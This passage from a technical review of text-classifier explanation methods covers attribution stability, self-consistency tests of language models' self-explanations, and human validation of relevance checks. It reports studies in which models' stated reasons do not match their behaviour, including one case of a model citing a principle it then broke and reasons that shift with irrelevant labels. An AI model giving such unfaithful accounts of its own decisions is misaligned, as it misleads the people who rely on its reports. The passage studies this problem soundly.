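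None of these experiments used text, and the results were better in the planted-word tests. With a suitable baseline, integrated gradients found nearly all the single planted tokens in full film reviews. The question there was whether a token mattered compared with its absence, which is close to the comparison integrated gradients makes, and one token decided the class. The method can therefore work when the question fits the baseline and the classifier is simple in this way. The scores alone can't show whether a given classifier is that simple.

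### Querying the classifier directly

The theorem doesn't limit what a developer can learn by other means. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a small enough change in one input, the gradient always distinguishes a noticeable effect from a negligible one. This works because the gradient doesn't depend on a distant baseline. But deleting a word is not a small change, so the guarantee is of limited use for text.

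They also analysed the most direct approach, which is to try other inputs and look at the output. To find out whether the output depends on an input, try n random values within a distance δ and report a dependence if the output ever moves by more than ε. This test never raises a false alarm, and even in the worst case it detects a real dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the inner bracket is 0.6, so five queries detect the dependence 92% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000.

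One query shows whether deleting a word from a text changes the classifier's prediction. Direct queries can also test global claims. If inserting a word changes the prediction in a share q of all texts, then testing n random texts reveals at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5%, 59 texts give a 95% chance. Tests that insert an identity word into a few dozen neutral sentences rely on this calculation.

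Explanations are still useful for deciding what to query. Testing every word in a vocabulary of 30,000 on 59 texts each would take 1.77 million queries, and testing every pair of words would be impractical. If explanations point to ten suspicious words, testing those takes only 590 queries. Some of the ten may turn out to be harmless, which matters little, but the list may also omit the word that matters.

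### Equally accurate classifiers with different explanations

Queries and explanations both describe one particular classifier. But developers retrain classifiers, and researchers often use explanations to draw conclusions about the data or the task. Those conclusions hold only if another classifier trained in the same way would have similar explanations.

Bogaert and colleagues tested this by training networks to label French-language articles from a Belgian broadcaster as news or opinion. They trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 articles and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the training texts and which units are temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the 100 most accurate networks did not differ significantly from one another.

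The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain how these 100 networks classified two short news texts. The correlation between explanations from different networks was only 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means unrelated ones. For another news text, which all the compared networks labelled correctly, the explanations for two networks highlighted mostly punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions. The explanation for a third highlighted political nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader who saw only the third explanation might well conclude that the network recognises news by its subject.

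The explanations may vary because the networks rely on different words, in which case each explanation could be faithful to its own network. Or the networks may behave alike, with relevance propagation turning small internal differences into different lists. The correlations don't show which is the case, but deleting the punctuation from the article and running both kinds of network on the result would help to tell.

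Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because a method that always highlighted the first word of a text would be perfectly stable, whatever the classifier relied on. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives and first-person pronouns. It produced the same explanation every time but was only 88.9% accurate.

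In a follow-up, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined what makes explanations more or less stable. They again trained 200 networks per task, kept a set with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and used only texts on which all of these agreed. For m networks with explanations e₁ to eₘ of the same text, their stability score is

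stability = (1/m) Σ corr(eₖ, mean of the other explanations)

The score is 1 if all the explanations are alike and about 0 if they are random. It is generally higher than the correlation between two explanations, because averaging removes much of the noise. If all pairs correlate equally and there are 100 networks, a stability of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two explanations. By the same conversion, the correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 from the earlier study correspond to stabilities of about 0.38 and 0.64.

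In the first task, each of 10,000 ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name decided the class. Stability was nearly perfect, and the explanations gave a high score only to the name. When Loncour and colleagues shuffled the words of every sentence before training, stability fell slightly for almost all of the 80 texts they examined. The networks still classified every test sentence correctly, so accuracy did not reflect the change.

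### Classes that lack a word of their own

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that one class contained "John" and the other was recognisable only by the absence of "John". Stability fell to about 0.7 for the class without a name.

An explanation that scores the words in a text cannot list a word that is missing from it. Suppose a classifier assigns the second class to every text without "John". Deleting words from such a text never changes the output, so omission gives every word a score of zero, as do Shapley values with an empty text as the starting point. These zeros are correct, though a developer could easily mistake them for a malfunction. Relevance propagation has to distribute the output over the words that are present, so it can't return all zeros.

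The words in these sentences carried no information about the class, so the score of 0.7 is less reassuring than it may look. Loncour and colleagues noticed that the words with the highest average relevance tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word. The networks' explanations may therefore agree partly about positions. Correlation also ignores the size of the relevance scores, so it can be high even when all the differences between words are tiny.

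Many practical classes, like the one without "John", are defined by what their texts lack. A comment is usually harmless because it contains no insult, and an e-mail is legitimate because it shows no signs of fraud. A relevance check that compares the words in the explanation with "harmless" would probably reject them, although the classifier may be working perfectly. A better test is to add what is missing. If inserting "John" into texts of the second class changes the prediction, the developer has found the rule that no explanation of those texts could show.

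The last comparison used real texts. One network separated abstracts about galaxies from abstracts about number theory, all from the preprint server arXiv, and another separated news articles from opinion articles. Explanations were significantly less stable for the articles than for the abstracts, and stability also differed between the two classes of articles. Loncour and colleagues suggested that galaxies and number theory have more distinctive vocabularies, which fits the networks' accuracy of 99.8% on abstracts and about 96% on articles. But the articles were also more than twice as long, in another language and classified by a different network, so vocabulary may not be the only reason.

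### Why no ranking can suit every training run

If two words carry nearly the same information, a network can rely on either without losing accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features, which for a text classifier would be words. They considered three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution score in that model.
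- It is stable if it is the same for all the models that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair and allows no ties.

"Complete" has a different meaning here than in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, where it concerned the sum of the scores.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores j above k and another that scores k above j. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But a faithful ranking must put k above j for the second model, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

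The conclusion follows directly from the assumption, so the main question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argued that it must hold if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Swapping the two features then turns any trained model into an equally good one with the opposite ranking, so each order should occur half the time. This argument doesn't quite fit BERT, because its earlier training has already given "superb" and "brilliant" different embeddings. Further training therefore need not treat the two words alike, even if they are interchangeable in the new data.

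Correlation alone isn't enough to make two features change places in an importance ranking. In medical data on breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but changed places in only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important. In a survey of 77 tabular datasets, 68% contained at least one correlated pair that was out of order in more than 10% of the models.

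Caraker and colleagues used word frequencies from the 20 Newsgroups text collection to train 50 classifiers based on decision trees. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of documents, and at least one of the top three was unstable in 91%. Yet only two pairs of words changed places often enough to count as unstable in the overall ranking, and the rankings from different classifiers had an average correlation of 0.905. Rankings can therefore correlate highly on average even when the top words, the only ones most users see, change often.

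Caraker and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on film-review sentences with five seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. They found that 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens were unstable, including "not" and "bad". They called this only suggestive evidence, because attention weights are not SHAP values and the theorem does not formally cover them.

Their remedy is to train M models, average the absolute SHAP values and report a tie where two features are indistinguishable. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. For two features whose scores differ by Δ on average, with a standard deviation of σ across models, the number of models needed to keep reversals to 5% is about

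M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If Δ is 0.15 of σ, about 120 are needed, which would take a lot of compute for a large network.

The average explanation across networks can differ from the explanation of every individual network. Suppose "superb" scores 0.6 and "brilliant" 0.2 in half of the networks, and the other half have the reverse. Both words average 0.4, which is a fair description of what training on these data produces, but no single network scores them equally. A developer who has deployed one of these networks needs to know which word it relies on. For that purpose, the network's own explanation is the right one, provided it is faithful, even though it varies from network to network.

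### Keywords for a whole class

Averaging over texts can also turn explanations of single predictions into a description of a class. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, did this for a collection of 38,760 web texts in eight classes, such as how-to guides, opinion and interactive discussion. They used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, in three steps:

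1. Split the texts at random into two thirds for training and one third for validation, train the network, and explain its predictions on the validation texts with integrated gradients. Rescale the scores so that long and short texts are comparable.
2. For every correctly predicted class, keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text and average each word's scores.
3. Repeat this 100 times with new splits. Keep a word only if it was selected in more than 60% of the runs, and drop words that occur in five texts or fewer.

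Most of the resulting keywords are easy to interpret. The top words for interactive discussion included "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer", and those for how-to guides included "how", "recipe" and "tips". On average, 82 of a class's top 100 keywords were not in any other class's top 100.

Rönnqvist and colleagues introduced the third step to remove spurious words, and it should remove those that appear only because of a particular split or seed. It can't remove a shortcut that is present throughout the collection. "Posting", for example, would turn up in every random split of the newsgroup posts and would probably pass the 60% threshold. The published lists contain some likely shortcuts. For the narrative class, which includes news, "afp" and "reuters", the names of two news agencies, were selected in 100% of the runs. For opinion, the highest-scoring keyword is "psalms", selected in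 94%. These words may predict the class well in this collection, but a news report from another source might not name an agency, and most opinion pieces don't mention psalms.

A stable keyword may not affect many predictions either. The ranking uses a word's average score, so a rare word with high scores can outrank a common one. "Lollies" and "kardashians" are among the top 15 keywords for the narrative class, selected in 66% and 76% of the runs, respectively. To judge how much such a word matters, a developer would also need to know how many predictions it affects.

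Averaging also hides context. A word that counts for the class in some texts and against it in others can still become a keyword, because the method keeps only each text's highest scores. Like TOKI's word pool, the keywords come only from correct predictions, though Rönnqvist and colleagues noted that the same procedure could be run on incorrect ones. That would be more useful for debugging, since a word that is prominent among the errors may be causing them.

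No word passed the threshold for the "spoken" class. The class was small, and the networks were poor at recognising it, with F1 scores that averaged 26% and varied widely between runs. The class may also lack distinctive words, but these results can't show which of these reasons explains the empty list. With no words listed, readers at least won't mistake the quirks of one training run for features of the class.

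Whether to average over training runs depends on the claim. Keywords from 100 networks support claims about what XLM-R tends to learn from this collection. For a global claim about one deployed classifier, the developer should average that classifier's explanations over texts only. The list should then include words that a second training run would not reproduce, since the deployed classifier may rely on them.

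### Testing a stated hypothesis

Someone who looks for a pattern in a set of explanations is likely to find the one they expected. *ExSum* (2022) addresses this by turning impressions into explicit rules about a text classifier's explanations, for example about the scores of strongly positive words. It measures how many cases a rule covers, how often the rule holds (its validity) and how precise it is. Rules based on very few explanations did poorly, and the results suggested that strong prior beliefs about the model could lead to wrong conclusions. Fitting a separate rule to each word gave the best coverage and validity but produced more than 500 rules. A set of nine rules with a target validity of 90% was manageable but too imprecise to give more than a crude picture.

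Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, extended this approach to patterns that involve many words at once. The user first states a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A selects the cases and B describes the expected explanation. For the newsgroup classifier, A could be "the post has a header and the prediction is atheism", and B "at least 30% of the attribution falls on the header". The validity of the hypothesis is

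validity = P(B | A)

Validity is the same whether the share is 31% or 95%, so Cinà and colleagues added two measures. Both measure how far the other explanations are from that of a reference text that satisfies the hypothesis. The median distance shows whether the explanations are similar to the reference explanation. The AUC is the probability that the explanation of a text satisfying B is closer to the reference explanation than the explanation of a text that doesn't.

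Here are two invented classifiers with five posts each. The distance between two posts is the difference between their header shares.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the header | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.65, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Reference post | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Validity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Median distance | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

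Four of the five posts satisfy the hypothesis for each classifier, but only the first classifier has consistent explanations. The second classifier's AUC is lower because of the post with a share of 0.95, which satisfies the hypothesis more clearly than any other post but is further from the reference than the post that fails. A low AUC can therefore result from the choice of reference, so Cinà and colleagues repeated the calculation with many reference points.

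They tested the method on question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They trained one BERT model only on passages with the answer in the first sentence and another on about as many passages with answers spread evenly. The main hypothesis was that the first sentence receives at least a given percentage (the threshold) of the SHAP attribution. For the biased model, the median distance was smallest at a threshold of 50%, and many passages had a share close to half. For the other model, most shares were around 10%, and the distance grew as the threshold rose. The method distinguished the two models, although a simple histogram of the shares would have shown much of the same difference.

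Semantic match partly justifies moving from local explanations to a global claim. The user fixes the hypothesis before the test and can't ignore the cases that don't fit, and a random sample of texts gives an estimate of how often the pattern occurs. But semantic match doesn't make the explanations themselves more faithful. Cinà and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on reasonably faithful explanations, and they used SHAP, to which the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies. A hypothesis about SHAP's attributions can be true of every text in the sample even when the corresponding claim about the classifier's behaviour is false.

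For many hypotheses, a developer can avoid this weakness by defining B in terms of outputs instead of scores. In the newsgroup case, B could be "deleting the header changes the predicted class", and its validity would be the share of posts where that happens. This version needs one extra query per post and no attribution method. Deletion usually leaves an unnatural text, but a post without its header is still ordinary writing.

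## Explanations that a language model gives of its own classification

LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients are procedures that someone applies to a classifier from outside. Many developers now classify texts by describing the task to a general language model, and they can ask the same model why it chose a label. Researchers call its answer a self-explanation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use the example "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", which a model labels negative. A developer could ask for any of these:

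- a word list, such as "dull, predictable, failed, engage"
- an edit, which is a version of the text with as few changes as possible that the model would label positive
- a free-text reason, such as a sentence about the film being boring and unoriginal

A developer can check a word list or an edit by running the model again, because both imply what the model would do with a different text. A free-text reason often doesn't imply anything definite enough to check this way.

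### The self-consistency test

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, set out the test for sentiment as follows:

1. Ask the model to classify the text as "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown".
2. Ask it for the words without which the sentiment could not be determined, or for an edit with the opposite sentiment.
3. If it gave a word list, replace those words in the text with a marker for redacted words. If it gave an edit, use the edited text.
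4. Open a new session and ask the model to classify the altered text, with the same instructions as before.
5. Pass the word list if the answer is now "unknown", and the edit if the answer is now the opposite label.

The test uses a new session because a model that can still see the request for a positive version may answer "positive" for that reason alone. For word lists, the test resembles comprehensiveness, which measures the drop in probability after deletion, but the test needs only a label, and many commercial models do not provide probabilities. These models also often refuse to choose a sentiment when words are missing, so the test allows "unknown" as an answer.

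Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, sentence entailment and two sets of reading questions. No kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and having the model itself blank out the important words for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only on film reviews, and its word lists only on entailment and the simpler set of questions. Rewording the requests made little difference to that model's results.

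These results cover only texts that the models classified correctly. The researchers had to exclude misclassified texts because a model that labels a positive review as negative could pass the test by returning the review unchanged when asked for a negative version. But developers most want explanations of mistakes, and *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports systematic differences between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

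A word list can fail the test even though the model used every word on it, for example if it names "superb" but an unlisted "brilliant" keeps the label in place. An edit can pass while revealing little about the classifier. In the example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the edited film is "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which would change the label that any competent sentiment classifier gives. Madsen and colleagues acknowledged that a model could pass by imitating human judgement well enough, without any information about how it classifies texts itself.

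### Edits from newer models

Kalyvas and colleagues ran the test for edits on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using film reviews and an entailment task. The table gives the share of edits that changed the model's own label, for some of these models when given the simplest prompt. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 | 3% | 22% |
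| Llama, 8 | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70 | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72 | 94% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size raised the share by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence, but even the largest made only 50% to 59% of their changes there.

In another version, the model first listed the important words and then changed only those. Its edits usually matched the human evidence better, but Kalyvas and colleagues concluded that they were less faithful, which their figures only partly support. Averaged over all the models and both tasks, 63% of these edits changed the label, compared with 62% for the simplest prompt and 65% when the model could see its original classification. The share fell on both tasks only for the three largest Qwen models. It is safer to conclude that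 matching the human evidence more closely did not make the edits noticeably more faithful.

The share of labels that change doesn't show whether an edit is larger than necessary. To measure that, a researcher must know the smallest change that would have worked, which is impossible to establish for a film review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore used short descriptions built from two to four facts, such as a person's age and education. They had each model classify every possible combination, up to 1,936 per task, and calculated

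excess distance = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest case with the other label)

where d is a distance scaled so that 1 is the full width of the data. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded in changing its own prediction, but its edits overshot by 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time.

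When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often made the opposite error and changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over seven models. Unstable predictions do not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3, because 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Mayne and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate session. All seven models are old by now, and current ones may not overshoot by the same amounts.

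With text, a developer can find out which parts of an edit were needed by undoing them. The edit to the film review makes three changes, so there are eight combinations of old and new wording, and the developer has already run two of them.

### Naming the most influential factors

A list of reasons can also include claims about which ones mattered most. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 models to name the three factors that most influenced each answer. In one task, the models chose a financial advisor for a client described by 18 facts. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules).

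For the risk ratings, the researchers measured a passage's necessity by deleting it and counting how often the rating changed. They measured its sufficiency by deleting the other risky passages and counting how often the rating stayed the same. For the advisor task, they changed or hid the client's details in similar ways.

| | Advisor | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
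| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers that left out a factor with higher necessity | 58% | 26% |
| Answers that left out a factor with higher sufficiency | 58% | 9% |

An omission here means that some unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones. The lower omission rates for prompt risk are less impressive than they look, because a model that names three of the risks present can leave out one at most, whereas the advisor task always leaves 15 facts unnamed. The models also named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings. Someone who monitored prompts by counting the stated reasons would therefore misjudge what drove the scores.

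More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors. The share of risk ratings that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 25% without reasoning to 3% at the highest reasoning setting. But its ranking of the factors in the advisor task did not improve steadily.

### Free-text reasons

Free-text reasons need another kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argued that a faithful reason should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in at most two features, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

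gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, for example, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain information an outsider could not supply. However, a model could provide such information without observing its own computation. If it tends to give a patient's age a lot of weight, that tendency could shape both its diagnoses and what it writes about them, which would be enough to make the explanation useful for prediction.

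Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. Despite this principle, it chose to swerve into the men when the researchers swapped the sexes.

The positive result is compatible with the poor edits that Mayne and colleagues found in 2025, because an explanation can be right that age matters without giving the age at which the answer changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations improved people's predictions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the similar cases.

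### True reasons that do not help

An explanation can be true and still lead the reader to a wrong prediction. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how language models explain decisions made by fixed rules, such as the eligibility rules for US public housing. One family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude it. Gemma 4 attributed the denial to the assets alone. This is correct, but the family would still be refused if it reduced its assets and applied again.

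Because the rules are known, a program can work out exactly when an explanation offers a way out. Arunkumar V rewrote seven rule systems as executable code with so few possible cases that the program could check them all. A reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the denial. If C is the set of facts that the explanation cites and the applicant may change, changing them can reverse the decision only if

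C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so citing only {assets} leaves out {home}. In six of the seven systems, citing only one of several reasons for a denial almost never showed how to reverse it.

Three language models then read the rules, the case and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true and whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed. The AUROC figures show how well each rating separated explanations that offered a way to get the request allowed from those that did not, where 0.5 is chance.

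| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for truth | AUROC, truth | AUROC, would it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The low figures for truth may not be the judges' fault, since a reason can be true even if changing it would not change the classification. A better test of the ratings is whether they identify explanations that disclosed a reason the rule system had recorded, and there the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.56. About 87% of the explanations disclosed such a reason, and the judges gave high marks to roughly that many, but their marks barely distinguished these explanations from the rest.

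The figure of 0.97 is also slightly less exact than the rules behind it, because another language model, Qwen3-14B, had to extract from each explanation the list of facts that the program evaluates. On 200 explanations that Arunkumar V labelled by hand, the hand-labelled and extracted lists led to the same verdict 95% of the time. The criterion is also generous, because it passes an explanation if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation does not suggest. When three smaller models had to tell applicants what to change, doing exactly what they advised worked for only 59% to 64% of the explanations that had passed.

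The language models in this study explained someone else's decision, so the results do not measure self-explanation. But a text can also contain several sufficient reasons for its label, as the review with "superb" and "brilliant" does, so it makes sense to ask for all of them. In the study, an instruction to name every rule helped all 14 open models that had offered a way to reverse the decision in fewer than 90% of denials with several reasons. When a model explains its own classification, a developer can test a suggested change by having the model classify the changed text, without needing a judge.

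### Compared with attribution scores

Free-text reasons can express things that a list of scored words cannot. A model can write that "not" reverses "good", that "bank" refers to a river, or that a comment is harmless because it contains no insult.

Attribution scores have the advantage that a program calculates them from the classifier's outputs or gradients, so they depend on what the classifier does, even when they are misleading. The network that produces the label also generates the text of a self-explanation, but nothing in the procedure makes that text depend on the steps that led to the label. A model trained on thousands of film reviews can write a convincing reason for calling a review negative, whatever those steps were.

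Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) give evidence in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that a language model's stated reasons can change with irrelevant cues. They had language models compare two summaries and explain their preference, and changed only the labels that attributed each summary to a language model or to an older algorithm that copies sentences from the source.

The models' preferences and explanations shifted substantially with the labels, although the summaries stayed the same. The effect was weaker when the models had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before stating a preference.

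*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a language model for reasons may also change its classification. A developer who will run the model without explanations should check that it gives the same labels when it has to explain them. The paper also notes that a model can answer differently when the same prompt is run twice, or when only the spacing or punctuation changes. A self-consistency test therefore needs a comparison with repeated runs on the unaltered text, since some labels would have changed even without an edit.

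One way to connect the two kinds of explanation is to calculate attribution scores for both the label and the self-explanation, then compare them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does this for tens of thousands of answers. Agreement between the scores shows that the same input words influenced both, but not that the explanation describes their influence correctly. Any errors in the attribution method also affect the comparison.

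Attribution is the only option for some new language models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer and cannot write a reason. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) examined seven of them. Each answer takes a single pass through the network, so the hundreds of runs that LIME or SHAP needs are practical. But the probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, which hides the effect of removing one of two redundant words. In one illustration, the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Calculating SHAP values from the log-odds made it easier to detect pairs of words where either was enough, but harder to detect pairs where the model needed both.

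## Validating the checks against human judgement

To measure how often a relevance check is right, researchers need predictions for which they already know the correct result. They can get some by planting shortcuts, but the designers of TOWER and TOKI relied mainly on people and measured how often the checks' results matched human judgements of the same explanations.

### TOWER and noisy training data

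Cho and colleagues first tested TOWER without human labels. They assumed that classifiers trained on noisier data make fewer well-founded predictions, so TOWER's score, the share of definite verdicts that were "well-founded", should fall as the noise increases. They trained four simple kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, on five datasets, after altering 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training texts in one of four ways. This produced about 1,600 classifiers. For each kind of alteration, the table gives the range of changes in the score between no noise and full noise.

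| Alteration | Steepest fall | Other end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Append a random sentence, the same one for every text of a class | −0.567 | −0.070 |
| Give the text a wrong label | −0.425 | −0.030 |
| Restore the headers and footers of newsgroup posts | −0.129 | +0.012 |
| Delete 30% to 70% of the words | −0.044 | +0.220 |

The appended sentence is an extreme kind of planted shortcut. At full noise, every training text of a class ends with the same sentence from a random Wikipedia article, so the classifier almost certainly learns it. Words from that sentence then appear in the explanations, and few of them are related to the class name. Cho and colleagues had also tried 96 configurations of TOWER and kept the one whose score fell most consistently with this kind of noise, so the steep falls in the first row are not an independent test.

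The headers are a more realistic test, since they are the shortcut that LIME exposed in the original newsgroup example. Restoring them to all the training posts lowered TOWER's score by at most 0.13, and raised it slightly for one kind of classifier. Deleting words made little difference in most cases. Cho and colleagues found this reasonable, because a classifier trained on damaged texts may make more mistakes and still use sensible words when it is right. But it also means that noise does not always produce the ill-founded predictions that the test assumes.

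### TOWER and human labels

For the second test, Cho and colleagues drew 501 correct predictions from eight classifiers that others had already trained, with roughly equal numbers that TOWER had classed as well-founded, ill-founded and undefined. Three of the researchers labelled the predictions, two for each, with the third joining in if those two disagreed. Each labeller first guessed the class from the text alone, so that they would have to read it, then saw LIME's top ten words and judged the explanation.

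The researchers discarded 139 predictions because someone had guessed the wrong class, 15 because nobody agreed and 19 by mistake. Of the remaining 328, they labelled 293 well-founded, 21 ill-founded and 14 undefined.

TOWER flagged 10 of the 21 ill-founded predictions, but its precision for them was 0.14, so about six of every seven flags were wrong. It passed 40% of the well-founded predictions. Overall, 130 of its 328 verdicts matched the human label, whereas always answering "well-founded" would have matched 293.

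The paper describes 60 of TOWER's 63 clear errors as predictions wrongly passed as trustworthy. This must be a mistake, because people labelled only 21 predictions as untrustworthy. The other figures imply that nearly all of these errors were false alarms.

TOWER's alarms were somewhat informative. About 14% of the predictions it called ill-founded were also labelled ill-founded by human judges, compared with about 4% of the rest. The alarms might help someone decide which explanations to read first, but they are far too weak to replace reading them.

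The noise test could not have revealed the main fault, because it measured only changes in TOWER's score. A check can wrongly fail 60% of a clean classifier's good predictions and still have a score that falls steeply once the classifier starts relying on a random sentence. The faults also differ, since an appended sentence fills the explanation with words from another subject, while an explanation of a well-trained classifier may mix several reasonable words with one or two odd ones. Cho and colleagues also suggested that sensible explanations of simple classifiers may look different from those of pretrained networks.

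The human labels have their own limits. All three labellers knew how TOWER worked, though they were told to ignore this. Discarding every text whose class someone had guessed wrongly also removes the cases where a classifier has learned something that people haven't. For example, this filter would probably remove most of the fake hotel reviews.

### TOKI's benchmark

Nguyen Tung and colleagues assembled a much larger test for TOKI, with 8,086 correct predictions from five sources. Only the smallest part has labels that people gave for this purpose. The researchers derived the others from existing studies:

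- *Crowd guesses.* Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, had shown crowd workers newsgroup posts and film reviews with the most important words highlighted. The workers guessed the classifier's answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A correct guess with a confidence of 4 or 5 counts as a vote for "well-founded". A wrong guess with high confidence, or a correct one with a confidence of 1 or 2, counts as a vote against.
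- *Overlap with human highlights.* CAMS contains social media posts about mental health, and HateXplain contains posts labelled for hate speech. In both, annotators had marked the words that justify the label. A prediction is well-founded if at least half of the ten words in the explanation are among them.
- *Ratings by researchers.* The Issues data come from a classifier that separates bug reports from other software issues. Researchers had rated each explanation +1, 0 or −1 on several criteria, of which the benchmark uses two: whether the words clearly relate to the prediction and whether they are unambiguous. An average above 0 means "well-founded", and one below 0 means "ill-founded".
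- *Direct annotation.* For 245 predictions from six classifiers, people judged the explanations directly and took the size of the attribution scores into account.

Under the overlap rule, if annotators marked only three words in a post, a list of ten words cannot score above 0.3, so the prediction counts as ill-founded even if those three words are at the top. In HateXplain, a list with a group's name at the top can count as well-founded if annotators marked the name as part of the reason, even though the classifier may flag any text that contains that name.

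### Accuracy and the base rate

Most predictions in the benchmark are well-founded, so a program can reach high accuracy without examining anything. Two other measures separate the kinds of error:

sensitivity = well-founded predictions passed / all well-founded predictions

specificity = ill-founded predictions caught / all ill-founded predictions

Their geometric mean, or G-mean, is

G = √(sensitivity × specificity)

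A program that passes every prediction has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is 0 no matter how common well-founded predictions are. The table gives the results for TOKI with LIME, and its last column shows the share of TOKI's alarms that were justified, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Data | Well-founded / ill-founded | Accuracy of always passing | TOKI's accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean | Justified alarms |
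|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd guesses | 311 / 47 | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.974 | 0.638 | 0.789 | 79% |
| CAMS | 1,206 / 739 | 0.620 | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.775 | 0.854 | 89% |
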